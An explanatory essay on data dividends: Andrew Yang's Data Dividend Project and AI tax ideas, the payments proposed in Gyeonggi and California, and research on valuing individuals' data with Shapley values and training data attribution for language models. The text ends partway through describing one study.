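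By that autumn he was describing something more modest. He said in AdExchanger's *Andrew Yang* that joining meant supporting data rights, following legislation, and taking part in class actions or other ways of getting paid. A class action is a lawsuit on behalf of everyone a company has harmed in the same way. His example was Facebook's $650 million settlement with Illinois users, whose faces it had scanned without proper consent.

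That settlement paid each claimant close to $400, but only once. The payments were that large because only about 1.6 million of nearly 7 million eligible people filed a claim. If everyone had claimed, the average would have been under $100, even before lawyers' fees. The money was also a penalty under an Illinois law that sets damages of at least $1,000 for each violation, so it is weak evidence of what Facebook would willingly pay for a face scan.

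The Project also joined a legal dispute over whether data have economic value. Users of Google's Chrome browser sued the company in July 2020 for taking their data when it had promised not to. In November, Bleichmar Fonti & Auld's *Andrew Yang Supports BFA’s Position That Personal Data Has Economic Value* (2020) announced that Yang and the Project had filed a brief on the users' side. In March 2021, the judge let most of the case go ahead and accepted that losing control of personal information can be an economic injury, which helped the case for treating data as property. In 2025, however, another judge refused to let the users sue as a class, which makes a payout to millions of people very unlikely.

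The November brief is the Data Dividend Project's last known public act. There is no known record that the project won a payment for its members, reached its target of a million members, or formally closed. Yang began a campaign for mayor of New York two months after the brief.

That autumn Yang also chaired the advisory board of the group behind Proposition 24, a ballot measure to strengthen California's privacy law, and voters passed it. It extended the right to opt out to cover data sharing for targeted advertising, which closed much of the gap that Google and Facebook had relied on. Yang predicted that the measure would "sweep the country." About twenty states have since passed general privacy laws, but these mainly let people see, delete or withhold their data and don't create a right to payment.

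### How much one person's data earns

Facebook is a good test of whether the payments would have been worth having if the Project had succeeded, because the company makes almost all its money from advertising based on what it knows about its users. Its revenue per user in the United States and Canada was about $164 in 2020 and about $227 in 2023, the last year for which its owner, Meta, published the figure.

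That is $19 a month if Facebook pays out all of its revenue, leaving nothing to cover its costs. Meta's operating profit was about 35 percent of its revenue in 2023. At that rate, a dividend of the entire operating profit on an average American or Canadian user would have been about $79 for the year.

Yang's lower figures, $20 to $100 a year, were plausible for a large platform, though $100 would have exceeded its average profit per user. His mention of thousands of dollars a month was not plausible. A payment of $2,000 a month is $24,000 a year, nearly 150 times what Facebook took in from each user when he said it. To match the Freedom Dividend's $1,000 a month, about 53 companies that earned as much per user as Facebook did in 2023 would have to give a person everything they earned from her.

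Yang's own estimate of the total gives a similar result. He said companies buy and sell Americans' data for more than $200 billion a year. Divided equally among some 255 million adults, that would be about $780 each, or $65 a month, which would help a laid-off worker with her electricity bill but could not replace a wage.

These figures are for data used in advertising, and the Project began more than two years before ChatGPT was released. AI companies may eventually earn more from people's data than advertisers do. But a payment based on advertising would still tend to be lower for someone out of work, because advertisers pay most to reach people with money to spend.

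### The privacy objection

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, opposed data dividends altogether. It regards privacy as a right and argues that if data has a price, people with little money will be the first to sell that right. Suppose a company offers $100 a year for permission to track everything a person does online. A lawyer can ignore the offer, but a worker who has just lost her job may feel she has to accept, so after a few years it would mainly be better-off people who still had privacy.

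The small sums make this worse. A worker who sells her browsing history for $100 still needs a job, and the company now knows that she has been searching for debt advice. It also has her signed consent, which makes it harder for her to complain later. If she were paid $20,000 a year, one could at least argue that she had made a good trade.

Californians have an alternative to selling their data. Since January 2026 they have been able to use a free state website to tell data brokers, companies that trade in personal information, to stop selling it. People no longer have to track down each broker, according to California Department of Technology's *California Gives Residents New Control Over Who Profits From Their Personal Data* (2026). PPC Land's *California's DROP platform hits 242,000 sign-ups in its first 8 weeks* reports that 242,000 people signed up in that time. That is nearly a quarter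 of the number Yang hoped to recruit in a year, without any offer of payment. The sign-ups show considerable interest in opting out, though they don't prove that these people would have turned down a payment.

Yang's reply is that people have already lost their privacy. They accept terms they haven't read, companies sell and resell their data, and users get none of the $200 billion. He argues that if the tracking is going to happen anyway, it's better to be paid for it. This is a fair answer to someone who wants to leave things as they are, but a weaker one to the EFF, which wants the law to limit the tracking. Yang also supported stronger privacy rights and saw no conflict between them and payment.

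Frank McCourt, a businessman who founded Project Liberty to give people control of their data, defends property in data on broader grounds, holding that data are both a human right and a property right. *Frank McCourt on the value of personal data* (Zuckerman, 2025) reports his claim that moving ownership from technology companies to individuals could be the largest redistribution of wealth in history, without any taxes. If he means Yang's $200 billion a year, the claim is far off, because Social Security alone pays Americans more than seven times as much. McCourt also calls our data "our personhood," which seems to mean that it's part of who we are. But people generally can't sell the things they hold as human rights, such as their votes.

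In *Personal Information as Property in the Mountain West* (2026), Jim Harper of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, takes the simpler position that personal information is property. The best argument for this view is that owners can say no. A homeowner doesn't have to sell her house, and the law punishes people who enter without permission. If data were property in the same sense, a company that took it without asking would be stealing, and people who want privacy would be better protected than they are now.

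That is a good argument for ownership, but it doesn't help people who need the money too much to refuse. A legislature could protect them by banning the sale of the most sensitive records, such as medical histories, much as labor law bans work below the minimum wage. But buyers may want those records most, in which case the ban would also reduce poor people's dividend.

The objection applies only to payments that require people to give up data. The Freedom Dividend would go to everyone, including people who refuse all tracking, so anyone who worries about both privacy and unemployment has a reason to prefer a flat payment funded by a tax.

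### Stop taxing labor and tax AI

Yang has not abandoned data ownership. The announcement of his keynote at MAICON 2026, a conference on AI and marketing, listed data as a property right among his topics, along with basic income and a modern safety net (Marketing AI Institute, *Andrew Yang*). But in his 2026 interviews he talks much more about taxes, and his reason for taxing AI companies has nothing to do with whose data they used.

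Yang argued on CNBC in March that the United States should stop taxing labor and start taxing AI. He explained afterwards in his newsletter that governments generally tax things they want less of, and that they should want more work when AI threatens jobs (Yang, in *Tax the Bots*). He said the proceeds could go toward a basic income, among other things. He cited Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who had suggested a "token tax" of 3 percent of revenue.

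Yang's evidence that jobs are at risk comes largely from private conversations. On Prof G Markets he described a chief executive who planned to cut 15 percent of his staff this year, 20 percent two years later and another 20 percent two years after that. Together those cuts would remove about 46 percent of the jobs. Yang says about a dozen executives have told him similar things. He doesn't name them, and although they had little reason to lie to him, executives planning such cuts are also the most likely to seek him out. Scott Galloway, one of the hosts, replied that he wouldn't have noticed anything unusual in the labor market without all the talk about AI.

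On CNBC again in June, Yang was asked whether companies were hiring fewer beginners because of AI. He said his own company was replacing junior analysts and junior engineers with it, according to *AI CEO On CNBC* (Richmond, 2026). He also argued that investors will want back the roughly $1 trillion that companies were planning to spend on data centers and other AI infrastructure, and that the money can only come from cutting staff. This is too strong, because companies can also earn it by selling new products or helping their existing workers produce more. But a business that spends heavily on AI certainly has a motive to cut payroll costs.

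Yang also argues that the tax system favors machines. He says almost half of what an employer spends on a young worker never reaches that worker. But the items he listed, 7 to 10 percent for payroll and other taxes and 8 to 11 percent for health insurance, add up to only 15 to 21 percent, and the worker does get the insurance.

Economists disagree about whether the bias exists. Daron Acemoglu and two co-authors put the effective tax on labor at about 25 percent and the tax on equipment and software at about 5 percent. Michel rejects that comparison in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, arguing that the low figure for equipment mostly reflects when companies can deduct its cost, and that most investment faces average rates between the mid-20s and the mid-30s. He adds that workers already bear the employer's payroll tax through lower pay, so cutting it wouldn't make them much cheaper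 to hire. If Michel is right, the swap would save fewer jobs than Yang expects, though it might raise pay for people who are still employed.

At the AI industry's present size, no tax rate would raise enough to pay every American adult $1,000 a month. Richmond reports that Microsoft's AI business was earning at a rate of $37 billion a year. A 3 percent tax on that would raise $1.1 billion a year, or about $4 for each American adult. For a 3 percent tax to fund the monthly payments, AI companies would need revenue of more than $100 trillion a year, over three times the size of the US economy. Yang said on Prof G Markets that 3 percent would be too low.

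Replacing taxes on labor would be nearly as hard. Individual income taxes raised $2.6 trillion in 2025 (Angelo, 2026, *Ex-presidential candidate Andrew Yang says it's time to 'stop taxing labor'*). Exempting only people who earn up to $100,000, who pay about 15 percent of that total, would cost around $390 billion a year, still far more than a 3 percent tax on AI could raise.

The two goals also conflict. The more the tax leads companies to keep their workers instead of buying AI, the less money it will raise for a basic income. A government might be happy with either more saved jobs or more revenue, but it can't count on the full benefit of both.

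A tax cut on wages would not directly help a worker who has already lost her job, though it might make it easier for her to get hired. Until then, she would depend on whatever share of the revenue went to payments, and Yang has not said how large that share would be.

### Income top-ups and $15,000 for families

Yang favors sending money to everyone partly because he has a low opinion of the alternatives. He told Prof G Markets that studies of government retraining programs found success rates of 0 to 15 percent. In Michigan, he said, someone opened a school to certify laid-off factory workers in business skills, collected the government money and closed, leaving the workers with worthless certificates. Galloway thought apprenticeships and technical training could still work if the government ran them properly, and Yang agreed about the skilled trades. But Yang expected politicians to keep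 talking about targeted help without delivering it, so he wanted an "AI dividend" for workers of every age to fill the gaps.

Galloway objected mainly to the word "universal," because he saw no reason for prosperous people like the three of them to receive a check. Yang answered that a universal payment avoids resentment between those who get it and those who don't, but then said he would be delighted with a negative income tax. In the version he described, the government would bring any adult with less than about $35,000 a year up to that level. Most people with good jobs would get nothing, so it is not a basic income.

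A displaced worker with no other income would receive $35,000 a year under this plan, far more than the $12,000 she would get from the Freedom Dividend. But if she found part-time work that paid $15,000, her top-up would fall to $20,000 and her total income would still be $35,000, so she would gain no money by working. Most negative income tax designs avoid this by withdrawing only part of the payment, perhaps 50 cents for each dollar earned, but that makes the program considerably more expensive.

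Yang guessed that the top-up would cost somewhere in the middle hundreds of billions of dollars a year, depending on the threshold, but topping up each adult to $35,000 would probably cost several times that. Spending $500 billion would bring only about 14 million people from nothing up to $35,000, and about 100 million Americans over the age of 16 are neither working nor looking for work. Many of them have pensions, but often of less than $35,000, and millions of people with jobs also earn less than that. Basing the top-up on household income would be cheaper, but would exclude a laid-off worker whose husband still had a decent salary.

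Yang proposed another figure in August. Scripps News' *Andrew Yang proposes $15K for families as AI transforms US economy* (2026) presents the payment as a response to economic problems that political leaders have been slow to confront. Its value to a displaced worker depends on what counts as a family. If each household received $15,000 a year, a person living alone would get more than under the Freedom Dividend, but a couple would get less than the $24,000 they would have received between them. Paying the country's more than 130 million households would cost about $2 trillion a year. Limiting the payment to parents with children at home would cut that cost by more than half, but would leave out the recent graduates whom Yang calls the canary in the coal mine.

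### Noble Mobile

Yang's one working payment scheme is Noble Mobile, a cell phone company he launched in September 2025. To reward customers for using their phones less, it gives them up to $20 back each month, depending on how much of their data they don't use. "Data" here means the gigabytes a phone downloads, not personal information.

Even so, the full refund is more than Facebook could have paid its average American or Canadian user under the Data Dividend Project. A customer can earn $240 a year by staying off her phone, while Facebook took in $227 per user in those countries in 2023.

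The company funds the payout from what customers pay for service, so a subscriber is getting back part of her own bill. The payout is justified as a way to encourage healthier habits, and it goes only to people who can afford a subscription. Yang told a reporter that the company has "thousands and thousands" of customers and makes money on each of them, according to The Next Web's *Andrew Yang says the next startup wave isn’t building AI*. He now sees a large opportunity for companies that lower the cost of housing, food and other basic needs as AI pushes down wages. He still supports a basic income, but is less confident that the government will provide one.

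## Gyeonggi Province's data dividend of 120 won

Gyeonggi Province, which surrounds Seoul, South Korea, and has more than 13 million residents, paid a data dividend four months before Yang started the Data Dividend Project. Between February 20 and 22, 2020, it credited 120 won, about 10 US cents, to each of 360,782 payment cards. The money came from records of the cardholders' purchases. Gyeonggi Province (2020) announced the payment as the first data dividend from any local government in the world.

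The payments totaled 43.3 million won, or about $36,000 at the time. A worker on South Korea's minimum wage, then 8,590 won an hour, earned 120 won in 50 seconds.

### How purchases became a payment

The cards carry local currency, prepaid money that Korean cities issue to keep residents' spending in neighborhood shops. A Suwon resident who loads money onto a Suwon Pay card can spend it only in Suwon, mostly at small businesses. KONA I, the private company that operated the cards, kept a record of each purchase.

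A set of questions and answers for residents, Gyeonggi Province's *The virtuous circle of data value*, explains what happened to the records from April to December 2019. Processing removed anything that identified a person and left the cardholder's gender and age group, the city that issued the card, the amount spent each week and a number for the shop. The data went to universities, research institutes and companies that wanted to study how to revive traditional markets and back-street shops. One finding was that most customers of Korean food franchises were in their forties and fifties. The province then applied a simple formula:

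Dividend per card = (revenue from the data − cost of processing) ÷ number of eligible cards

The province did not name the buyers or publish the price. The 43.3 million won was what remained after the formula deducted costs, so the buyers may have paid much more. A month earlier, the province had also opened a website that offered some regional economic data free and charged for premium data, according to Lee Young-gyu's *'Gyeonggi Regional Economic Portal' to Open on the 21st*.

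The province's announcement describes the recipients as people who had consented to this use of their data. But the questions and answers describe the processed records as statistics with no personal information, and the consent they discuss at length is the cities'. KONA I's contract required it to consult a city before running any additional business on the card platform, and the province's legal advice was that the dividend counted as additional business. Twenty of the province's 31 cities and counties took part. Any card with a purchase in those nine months qualified without an application, and residents had no say in the price.

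The province paid the same amount for each card, whether its owner had bought one coffee or nine months of groceries. It gave no reason, but there are plausible ones. Buyers wanted totals for groups of people, and a single card hardly changes a total. KONA I knew what each card had spent and could have paid in proportion, but with an average payment of 120 won, the calculation might have cost more than it was worth. Equal payments were also kinder to anyone who had lost a job and was buying less.

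The province paid 120 won per card rather than per person, so someone with two eligible cards received 240 won. It defended this by arguing that a second card did more for the local economy.

Choi and Shin (2021), in *A Study on Expansion Proposal of Data Dividend Qualification*, ask whether only the shoppers had a claim to the dividend. They list four ways to add value to data: producing them, processing them, adding detail, and selling or using them. They argue that the card platform could also qualify, because raw records can't be sold until someone processes them. For food delivery apps, they would include the riders, whose trips add routes, delivery times and customer reviews to the original order. The point about riders is a good one because proposals to pay users rarely mention them. The platform's claim is weaker because the province had already deducted the cost of processing. If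 the platform had also taken half of what was left, the dividend would have been 60 won per card.

### What Governor Lee expected and what happened

Lee Jae-myung, then the province's governor and South Korea's president since June 2025, compared data to rice, a staple everyone depends on. He said big technology companies made enormous profits from data while the people who produced the data were not fairly rewarded. He called the payment an experiment that "heralds the beginning of a new era" and expected private companies and the national government to follow. The province admitted the amount was small and presented it as a precedent. At a forum in the National Assembly that day, participants predicted dividends would grow as the trade in data grew.

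That prediction is only partly right. If the province had signed up another million cardholders and sold their records at the same rate, its revenue would have risen, but the payment per card would still have been 120 won. The payment per card rises only if buyers pay more for the same records or if more buyers pay for them. Any number of buyers can use the same records, but the province would have needed about ten times the net revenue to pay each cardholder a dollar.

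Lee was also a leading supporter of basic income, and his province's flat payments were much larger than the data dividend. Its youth basic income gave 24-year-olds 250,000 won in local currency every three months. In April 2020 it paid every resident 100,000 won as pandemic relief, and these payments cost about 30,000 times as much in total as the data dividend.

Local currency has a drawback for people without a wage, who can't use it to pay rent. Some residents tried to sell their pandemic money online for less than its face value, and the province threatened to prosecute them, according to Asia Economy's *Gyeonggi Disaster Basic Income 'Smooth Sailing'... Strong Response to 'Illegal Kkang'*.

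The province had described the data dividend as a "one-off pilot trial" that it would build on after hearing people's views. There is no known record of a second payment. In September 2021, a year and a half after the dividend was supposed to begin compensating people for their data, Lee opened an international forum on data by complaining that individuals "receive no compensation" for the data they produce, as Lee Young-gyu (2021) reported in *Lee Jae-myung*. By 2024 the province was buying card-spending data with 11 cities and counties and giving it away, according to Asia Economy's *Gyeonggi-do Opens Card Spending and Mobility Data for Free...Nation's First*. Giving data away may well help local shops more than selling it would, but it leaves no revenue to share out.

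The idea reached national politics, where two members of the Democratic Party drew opposite conclusions about basic income. In June 2020 Lee Kwang-jae proposed public exchanges that would sell data on health, transport and construction and pay a "participation income" to the people who supplied it. He preferred targeted help for vulnerable people to a basic income, which he thought would be hard to fund from general taxes, according to Park and Jo's *Concept of 'Participation Income' Instead of Basic Income Through Data Exchange*. So Byung-hoon was planning a bill for a basic income funded by fees on the use of data, according to Park's *Democratic Party to Propose Party-Line Bills on Data Agency and Data Exchange*. Judging by the Gyeonggi payment, neither man could have expected much money from selling records. The citizen dividend that South Koreans have debated in 2026 would be funded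 by taxes instead.

People in Gyeonggi now have much larger sums in mind than the data dividend, which came to about 13 won a month over the nine months of purchases behind it. *AI 공유부(富) 인지도 5.5%… 역량･소득 낮을수록 더 모른다* (2026) reports a survey of 4,700 residents by the province's Gyeonggi Research Institute about sharing the wealth that AI creates, an idea two-thirds of them had never heard of. The largest group, 43 percent, chose 100,000 to 500,000 won a month as a suitable AI dividend, and 65 percent said they would spend it on basic living costs. Lee Seung-hwan, who heads the institute's AI research, warns that nobody has yet settled what a data tax would apply to or how to value the data.

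### California's data dividend

California's governor promised a data dividend a year before Gyeonggi paid one. In his first *State of the State* address, Newsom (2019) spoke of workers who were "too often displaced, devalued, and disconnected from the social safety net." A few sentences later, he said that consumers should share in the wealth that companies create from their data. He had asked his team to develop a proposal for a data dividend because "your data has value, and it belongs to you." He didn't say who would pay, how much or when.

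Three months later, Newsom's team was working with data scientists and legislators on what form the dividend might take. Los Angeles Times' *Newsom wants companies collecting personal data to share the wealth with Californians* (2019) describes three designs under discussion. Companies could pay part of their revenue into a state fund like Alaska's, and residents would share some of its profits. Companies could also pay people directly for permission to sell their data, or the state could tax the companies and distribute the proceeds. Jaron Lanier met with legislators to discuss possible models. State senator Henry Stern proposed a joint committee to study the matter, and one Senate committee approved his proposal.

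The officials had little idea what the data were worth, because companies kept their valuations to themselves and no public agency checked them. Olaf Groth, who ran an advisory think tank, warned that if large companies paid customers a small percentage of their revenue, each payment would probably be "too tiny to matter much." Facebook, for example, reported revenue of $164 per American or Canadian user in 2020, and two percent of that would have been $3.28 for the year.

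Dividing the money raised another problem. Ioana Marinescu, who co-wrote the study of Alaska's dividend and employment, said in Forbes' *California Wants To Copy Alaska And Pay People A 'Data Dividend'* that Alaskans all get the same amount because the oil belongs to them equally. She added that people can ask whether their data are worth more than their neighbor's. Gyeonggi ignored these differences, which is easy to do when the whole payment is 10 cents, but people would argue about them if the payment were $1,000 a month.

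Others disliked the whole plan. The EFF, which later opposed Yang's project, wanted any dividend to take the form of stronger privacy law. The Pacific Research Institute complained in *California "Data Dividend" Plan Would Hurt Consumers, Increase Government Power* that Newsom had given almost no details in the speech and few or none since. A group of scholars and practitioners responded with a detailed plan in the Berggruen Institute's *A Data Dividend that Works*, which treats data as a collective good.

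No payment followed. *Newsom and lawmakers bow to Google, sticking it to the news industry* (2024), a Los Angeles Times political column, says "nothing came of" the idea. It doesn't explain why, but it describes how Newsom responded when legislators were working on something similar. One bill would have made large platforms pay news organizations for their articles. Another, from state senator Steve Glazer, would have charged platforms a fee for extracting data if they earned more than $2.5 billion a year from advertising to Californians. The fee would have raised $1 billion a year, half for tax credits toward reporters' salaries and 40 percent for schools.

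Bob Hertzberg, a former state senator who negotiated for the first bill, said Newsom was not going to sign either one because he "viewed them as a tax." Instead, the state and Google made a deal that needed no legislation. Together they would provide nearly $250 million over five years to support journalism.

His opinion of those bills in 2024 doesn't prove what stopped the dividend in 2019. But a governor who rejects anything that looks like a tax on technology companies has ruled out one of the three designs, and probably the Alaska-style fund too, since companies would have to pay into it. The remaining option, direct payments for permission to sell data, would have paid people little, and privacy groups were bound to oppose it.

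### Why the payment was so small

The 120 won is weak evidence about the value of data in general. The province sold a narrow product, nine months of shopping in 20 cities and counties, to buyers who mostly wanted to study local shops, and nothing suggests that it tried to get the highest price. Other data cost far more. Choi and Shin found a processed set of fire videos listed on the Korea Data Exchange for 20 million won, nearly half of what the 360,782 cards earned in total. AI developers use much larger and more varied collections. Monopsony and overlapping data can also keep a price far below what the data are worth to the buyer.

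Gyeonggi's formula distributes only the money paid for these particular records, minus costs. Choi and Shin point out that most companies don't sell their data, but use them to improve their own business. A delivery app that learned from its orders where to send riders might make a lot of money without selling any data, and its customers would receive nothing under the formula. People would also receive nothing from an AI company that trained a model on their writing and sold subscriptions to it.

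To reach that money, a government has to charge something broader than data sales. Because Glazer's fee applied to large platforms' advertising business, it would have raised about $26 a year for each of California's 39 million residents, roughly 250 times the Korean payment. That still isn't much for someone without a job. Nobody can say how much advertising revenue came from one person's records, so the state would also have to find another basis for dividing the money.

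## Paying each person what their data is worth: the simulations

An agency that had collected money from AI companies could try to divide it by merit, paying more to the people whose data improved a model most. Neither Gyeonggi nor California measured this, but computer scientists can do it for small models. They change the training data, train the model again and see how its test score changes. Between 2019 and 2023, a few of them simulated dividends this way and found that a person's measured merit depended heavily on technical choices that the person would never see.

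### Leave-one-out and the Shapley value

The simplest measure is leave-one-out value, which is how much a model's score falls when one person's data are missing:

Leave-one-out value of person *i* = *v*(everyone) − *v*(everyone except *i*)

Here *v* is the number of points that a group's data add to the score.

Suppose A and B have each explained the same knitting stitch, so their data are near-duplicates, and C has explained something else. Adding A's data, B's data, or both raises the score by 20 points. C's data add 10 points in every case, so all three people's data together raise the score by 30.

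Without A, the model still learns the stitch from B, so A's leave-one-out value is zero. B's is also zero, and C's is 10. The payments cover only 10 of the 30 points, although the other 20 would disappear if A and B both withdrew. A streaming service can underpay viewers with similar tastes for the same reason.

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a different rule in 1953. Imagine that people join one at a time, and credit each of them with the points the score gains when they join. The Shapley value is a person's average credit over every possible order:

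φᵢ = (1/*n*!) × Σ [*v*(*P* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*P*)]

The sum covers all *n*! orders in which *n* people can join (six orders for three people), and *P* is the group that joined before person *i* in each order.

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| A, C, B | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| C, A, B | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 20 | 10 |
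| C, B, A | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Each person gets 10 points, so the payments add up to the full 30. *On Shapley Value in Data Assemblage Under Independent Utility* (2022) explains that the Shapley value is the only division that meets a full set of fairness conditions. These include that people whose data never add anything get nothing, that equal contributions earn equal pay, and that the whole sum is paid out.

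Applying the rule exactly takes a lot of computation, because it requires a score for every possible combination of people. Three people form eight combinations, counting the empty one, and 30 people form more than a billion.

The values also apply only to one fixed set of data. *Efficient computation and analysis of distributional Shapley values* (2020) points out that even a slight change in the data requires recalculating every value. If a fourth person explained the same stitch, A and B would each drop from 10 points to 6.7, though their own contributions hadn't changed. A laid-off worker's dividend could therefore shrink each time someone else wrote about her subject.

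### Bax's method for people and groups

*Computing a Data Dividend* (Bax, 2019) uses a jigsaw puzzle to show why people's pay shouldn't depend on the order in which they contribute data. If only the finished puzzle is worth money, and the money goes to whoever finishes it, everyone will hide a piece, hoping to place it last. Shapley's rule averages over every possible order, so each piece comes last equally often and earns the same.

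Bax found fast ways to calculate Shapley values for two simple kinds of model. The first sorts past cases into bins and predicts the majority outcome in each bin. Only the number of records with each outcome matters, so Bax can count combinations instead of testing them one by one. The second predicts the majority outcome among the past cases most similar to a new one. Valuing every record for this kind of model takes little longer than sorting the records by similarity.

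Suppose a shop uses customer records to predict whether a new visitor will like a product. In one of Bax's examples, a correct prediction earns 100, a wrong one loses 500, and a tie means no prediction. If two records support the correct prediction and one supports the wrong one, the shop earns 100. The Shapley values are then 150 for each of the first two customers and minus 200 for the third. Under a strict merit rule, the third customer would have to pay just because her tastes differ from the visitor's, even though she didn't lie or make a mistake.

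For groups, Bax uses the Owen value, which averages over the orders in which whole groups could join and then over the orders within each group. If A and B formed a union, it would add 20 points whenever it joined, and each member would get 10, no more than before. But a buyer who used leave-one-out could no longer pay them nothing, because leaving out the union would lose 20 points.

Bax warned that paying for data would encourage people to submit false or duplicated records. Groups can cheat too, as *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (2025) shows with what it calls the "shell company attack". Suppose either half of A's knitting collection is enough to teach the stitch. If A registers the two halves under different company names, there are three interchangeable suppliers. A's two companies together receive 13.3 points and B receives 6.7.

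Bax also expected valuable data to come disproportionately from people who resemble big spenders, so paying people according to their data's value might increase inequality. Later that year, researchers ran simulations to see how unequal the payments could become.

### The 2019 simulations

In *Mapping the Potential and Pitfalls of "Data Dividends"* (2019), Vincent, Li and colleagues simulated dividends for ten data sets that researchers commonly use. Four were for financial predictions, such as a person's income or whether a borrower would repay. Two were medical, three contained text (spam and online reviews), and one contained pictures of clothes. The training sets had between 242 and 420,000 records.

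They ran two standard statistical methods, logistic regression and support vector machines, on nine of the data sets, and a small neural network on the clothing pictures. Retraining a model 420,000 times was infeasible, so they estimated leave-one-out values with influence functions, which need no retraining. On random samples of 100 records, the estimates correlated with the values from actual retraining at 0.93 for logistic regression and 0.63 for support vector machines. For the neural network, the type closest to today's AI, the correlation was only 0.24.

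Many records had negative values, and Vincent and colleagues assumed that no early dividend would put people in debt, so they tried four rules for turning the values into payments of zero or more. The last column of the table compares the median payments of demographic groups, giving the lower median as a share of the higher one, averaged over pairs of groups.

| Rule | How it sets payments | Lower group's median payment |
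|---|---|---|
| Shift | Raises every score by the same amount until the lowest is zero | 100% |
| Binning | Pays records in the top half twice as much as the rest | 70% |
| Absolute value | Pays for the size of the effect, helpful or harmful | 56% |
| Clipping | Pays nothing for harmful records and pays the others in proportion | 24% |

Each rule has a reasonable defense. Even paying for harmful records makes some sense, because an oddly written "7" that causes a model to make errors may help its developers notice a kind of handwriting they had overlooked.

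To measure inequality, Vincent and colleagues used the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone receives the same amount and 100 when one person receives everything. Incomes in the United States scored 39.1. When each person supplied one record, the shift rule gave low scores, but some dividends scored around 80 under absolute value and clipping. In the income data, a few people received $25 to $50 when the average payment was $1.

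The demographic comparisons used the three data sets that recorded age and sex, one of which also recorded race. Under the absolute value rule, the median man in the income data received 2.5 times as much as the median woman. In the credit data, people under 40 received 1.5 times as much as older people. For each demographic characteristic recorded in each data set, at least one rule gave some group a median payment below 80 percent of another group's. US labor regulators have used this threshold to detect discrimination in hiring.

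It is hard to attribute these differences to merit. A record in the income data consists of facts such as a person's age, schooling and occupation. People can't make their records more useful by trying harder, and could change much of the information only by lying.

The shift rule avoids these gaps, but mostly by removing the measured differences between records. Most scores are tiny, so when one very harmful record raises all of them by a large amount, the payments become almost equal. Vincent and colleagues found very little difference between this rule and paying the same for every record, so an agency would do a great deal of computing for nearly the same result.

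Reviews from Amazon and Yelp raised another difficulty, because a few people had written a large share of them. The shift rule paid close to a flat rate per review, so the dividend was very unequal. When Vincent and colleagues added up each reviewer's scores before setting payments, the Gini index never rose above 1.6. But then someone who had written 500 useful reviews would receive about the same as someone who had written one, so this method also rewards merit poorly.

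These figures show how one dividend is split, not how it changes people's total incomes. Vincent and colleagues point out that a very unequal dividend could still reduce inequality if the people it paid most were poor.

### Choosing what counts as merit

In a follow-up paper, *Sharing the Winnings of AI with Data Dividends*, Vincent and Hecht (2023) examined the problem with what they call "meritocratic" valuation. They used a variant of the Shapley value that lets a designer emphasize what a record adds to a small collection (around 25 records in their tests) or to a larger one (around 175). Neither emphasis is wrong, but in artificial data with two categories, the most helpful record was worth 7.3 points of accuracy when they emphasized small collections and 0.7 when they emphasized larger ones.

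The values also depended on how many categories the model sorted records into. With 16 categories instead of two, the top value fell from 7.3 to 2.9 under the first emphasis, but the values spread further apart under the second. Two honest officials could therefore value the same kind of contribution very differently.

Vincent and Hecht simulated household payments averaging $2,000, using incomes drawn from US census data. They measured inequality by the share of total income that would have to change hands to make all incomes equal. Paying every household $2,000 lowered that share by 0.7 percentage points, and paying $4,000 to households below the median lowered it by 1.4. Payments based on data value sometimes reduced inequality about as much as the targeted payments when poorer people had more valuable data, but some designs increased inequality when richer people had more valuable data.

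Vincent and Hecht thought the second outcome more likely, because technology often works less well for disadvantaged people. An official could counter this by choosing a different test to produce the scores. A test made up of legal questions will make lawyers' writing look valuable, and one about small farms will do the same for advice on crop disease. Vincent and Hecht suggested testing how well a model serves disadvantaged groups, which would make the dividend "restorative". That may be a good policy, but the payments would then depend on a decision about whom to help, and an agency could carry out that decision more cheaply without valuing anyone's data.

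### Tracing a language model's answers to its training data

The simulations used simple models, and methods have improved since. Training data attribution is the attempt to find which training examples led a model to produce a particular output. Many current methods for language models build on influence functions:

Influence of document *d* on answer *q* = ∇L(*q*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇L(*d*)

The term ∇L(*d*) describes how learning from the document would adjust each of the model's internal numbers, and ∇L(*q*) describes the adjustments that would make the answer more likely. If the two point the same way, the document gets a high score. *H* corrects for how much each adjustment would worsen the model's fit to the rest of the training data. *H* is far too large to calculate exactly for a language model, and methods such as TRAK, TrackStar and EK-FAC differ mainly in how they approximate it.

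These methods now run on large models. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a software library of the same name that scored training passages for models with up to 110 billion parameters, using four high-end AI chips. But each run scored only 512 passages, and running on a large model doesn't show that the scores are right.

To check the scores' accuracy, Liu and colleagues trained three models further on 512 short passages, about 49,000 words in all. They then removed 50 passages, one at a time, and retrained the models after each removal. For GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the best scores had a correlation of 0.845 with the true effects of removal. The largest model they checked this way had 7 billion adjustable numbers. These results are good, but the text was shorter than most novels, and developers train commercial models on trillions of words.

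Tracing a fact to its sources is even harder when many documents state it. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught invented facts to a model with 4 billion parameters, so they knew which documents it had learned each fact from. When each fact appeared in only one document, TRAK found about 90 percent of the right documents. When each appeared in 50 differently worded documents, TRAK found less than 10 percent, and EK-FAC's success rate fell from 70 to 45 percent. Dozens of web pages may state the same fact, so a dividend would have to work under the harder condition.

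Yu and colleagues also found a remedy, which is to count only the ten highest-scoring tokens and use a formula that gives more weight to words the model already predicts confidently. Standard methods average over the whole document, which dilutes the useful evidence because it usually sits in a few words. The changes brought several methods close to a perfect score on one task. In a separate test, removing the documents that TRAK ranked highest reduced a retrained model's factual accuracy by 8 percent with the original formula and by 40 percent with the new one. These methods are therefore quickly becoming more reliable, though Yu and colleagues still advise caution in using them to assign credit.

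Facts learned from ordinary text remain difficult to trace to their sources. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small models on up to 5.6 billion tokens. For facts such as the capital of Poland, they deleted the sentences that mentioned both Warsaw and Poland, and many that mentioned only one of them, then trained a second model. For each fact that only the first model got right, they took the ten sentences that each of three attribution methods rated most influential.

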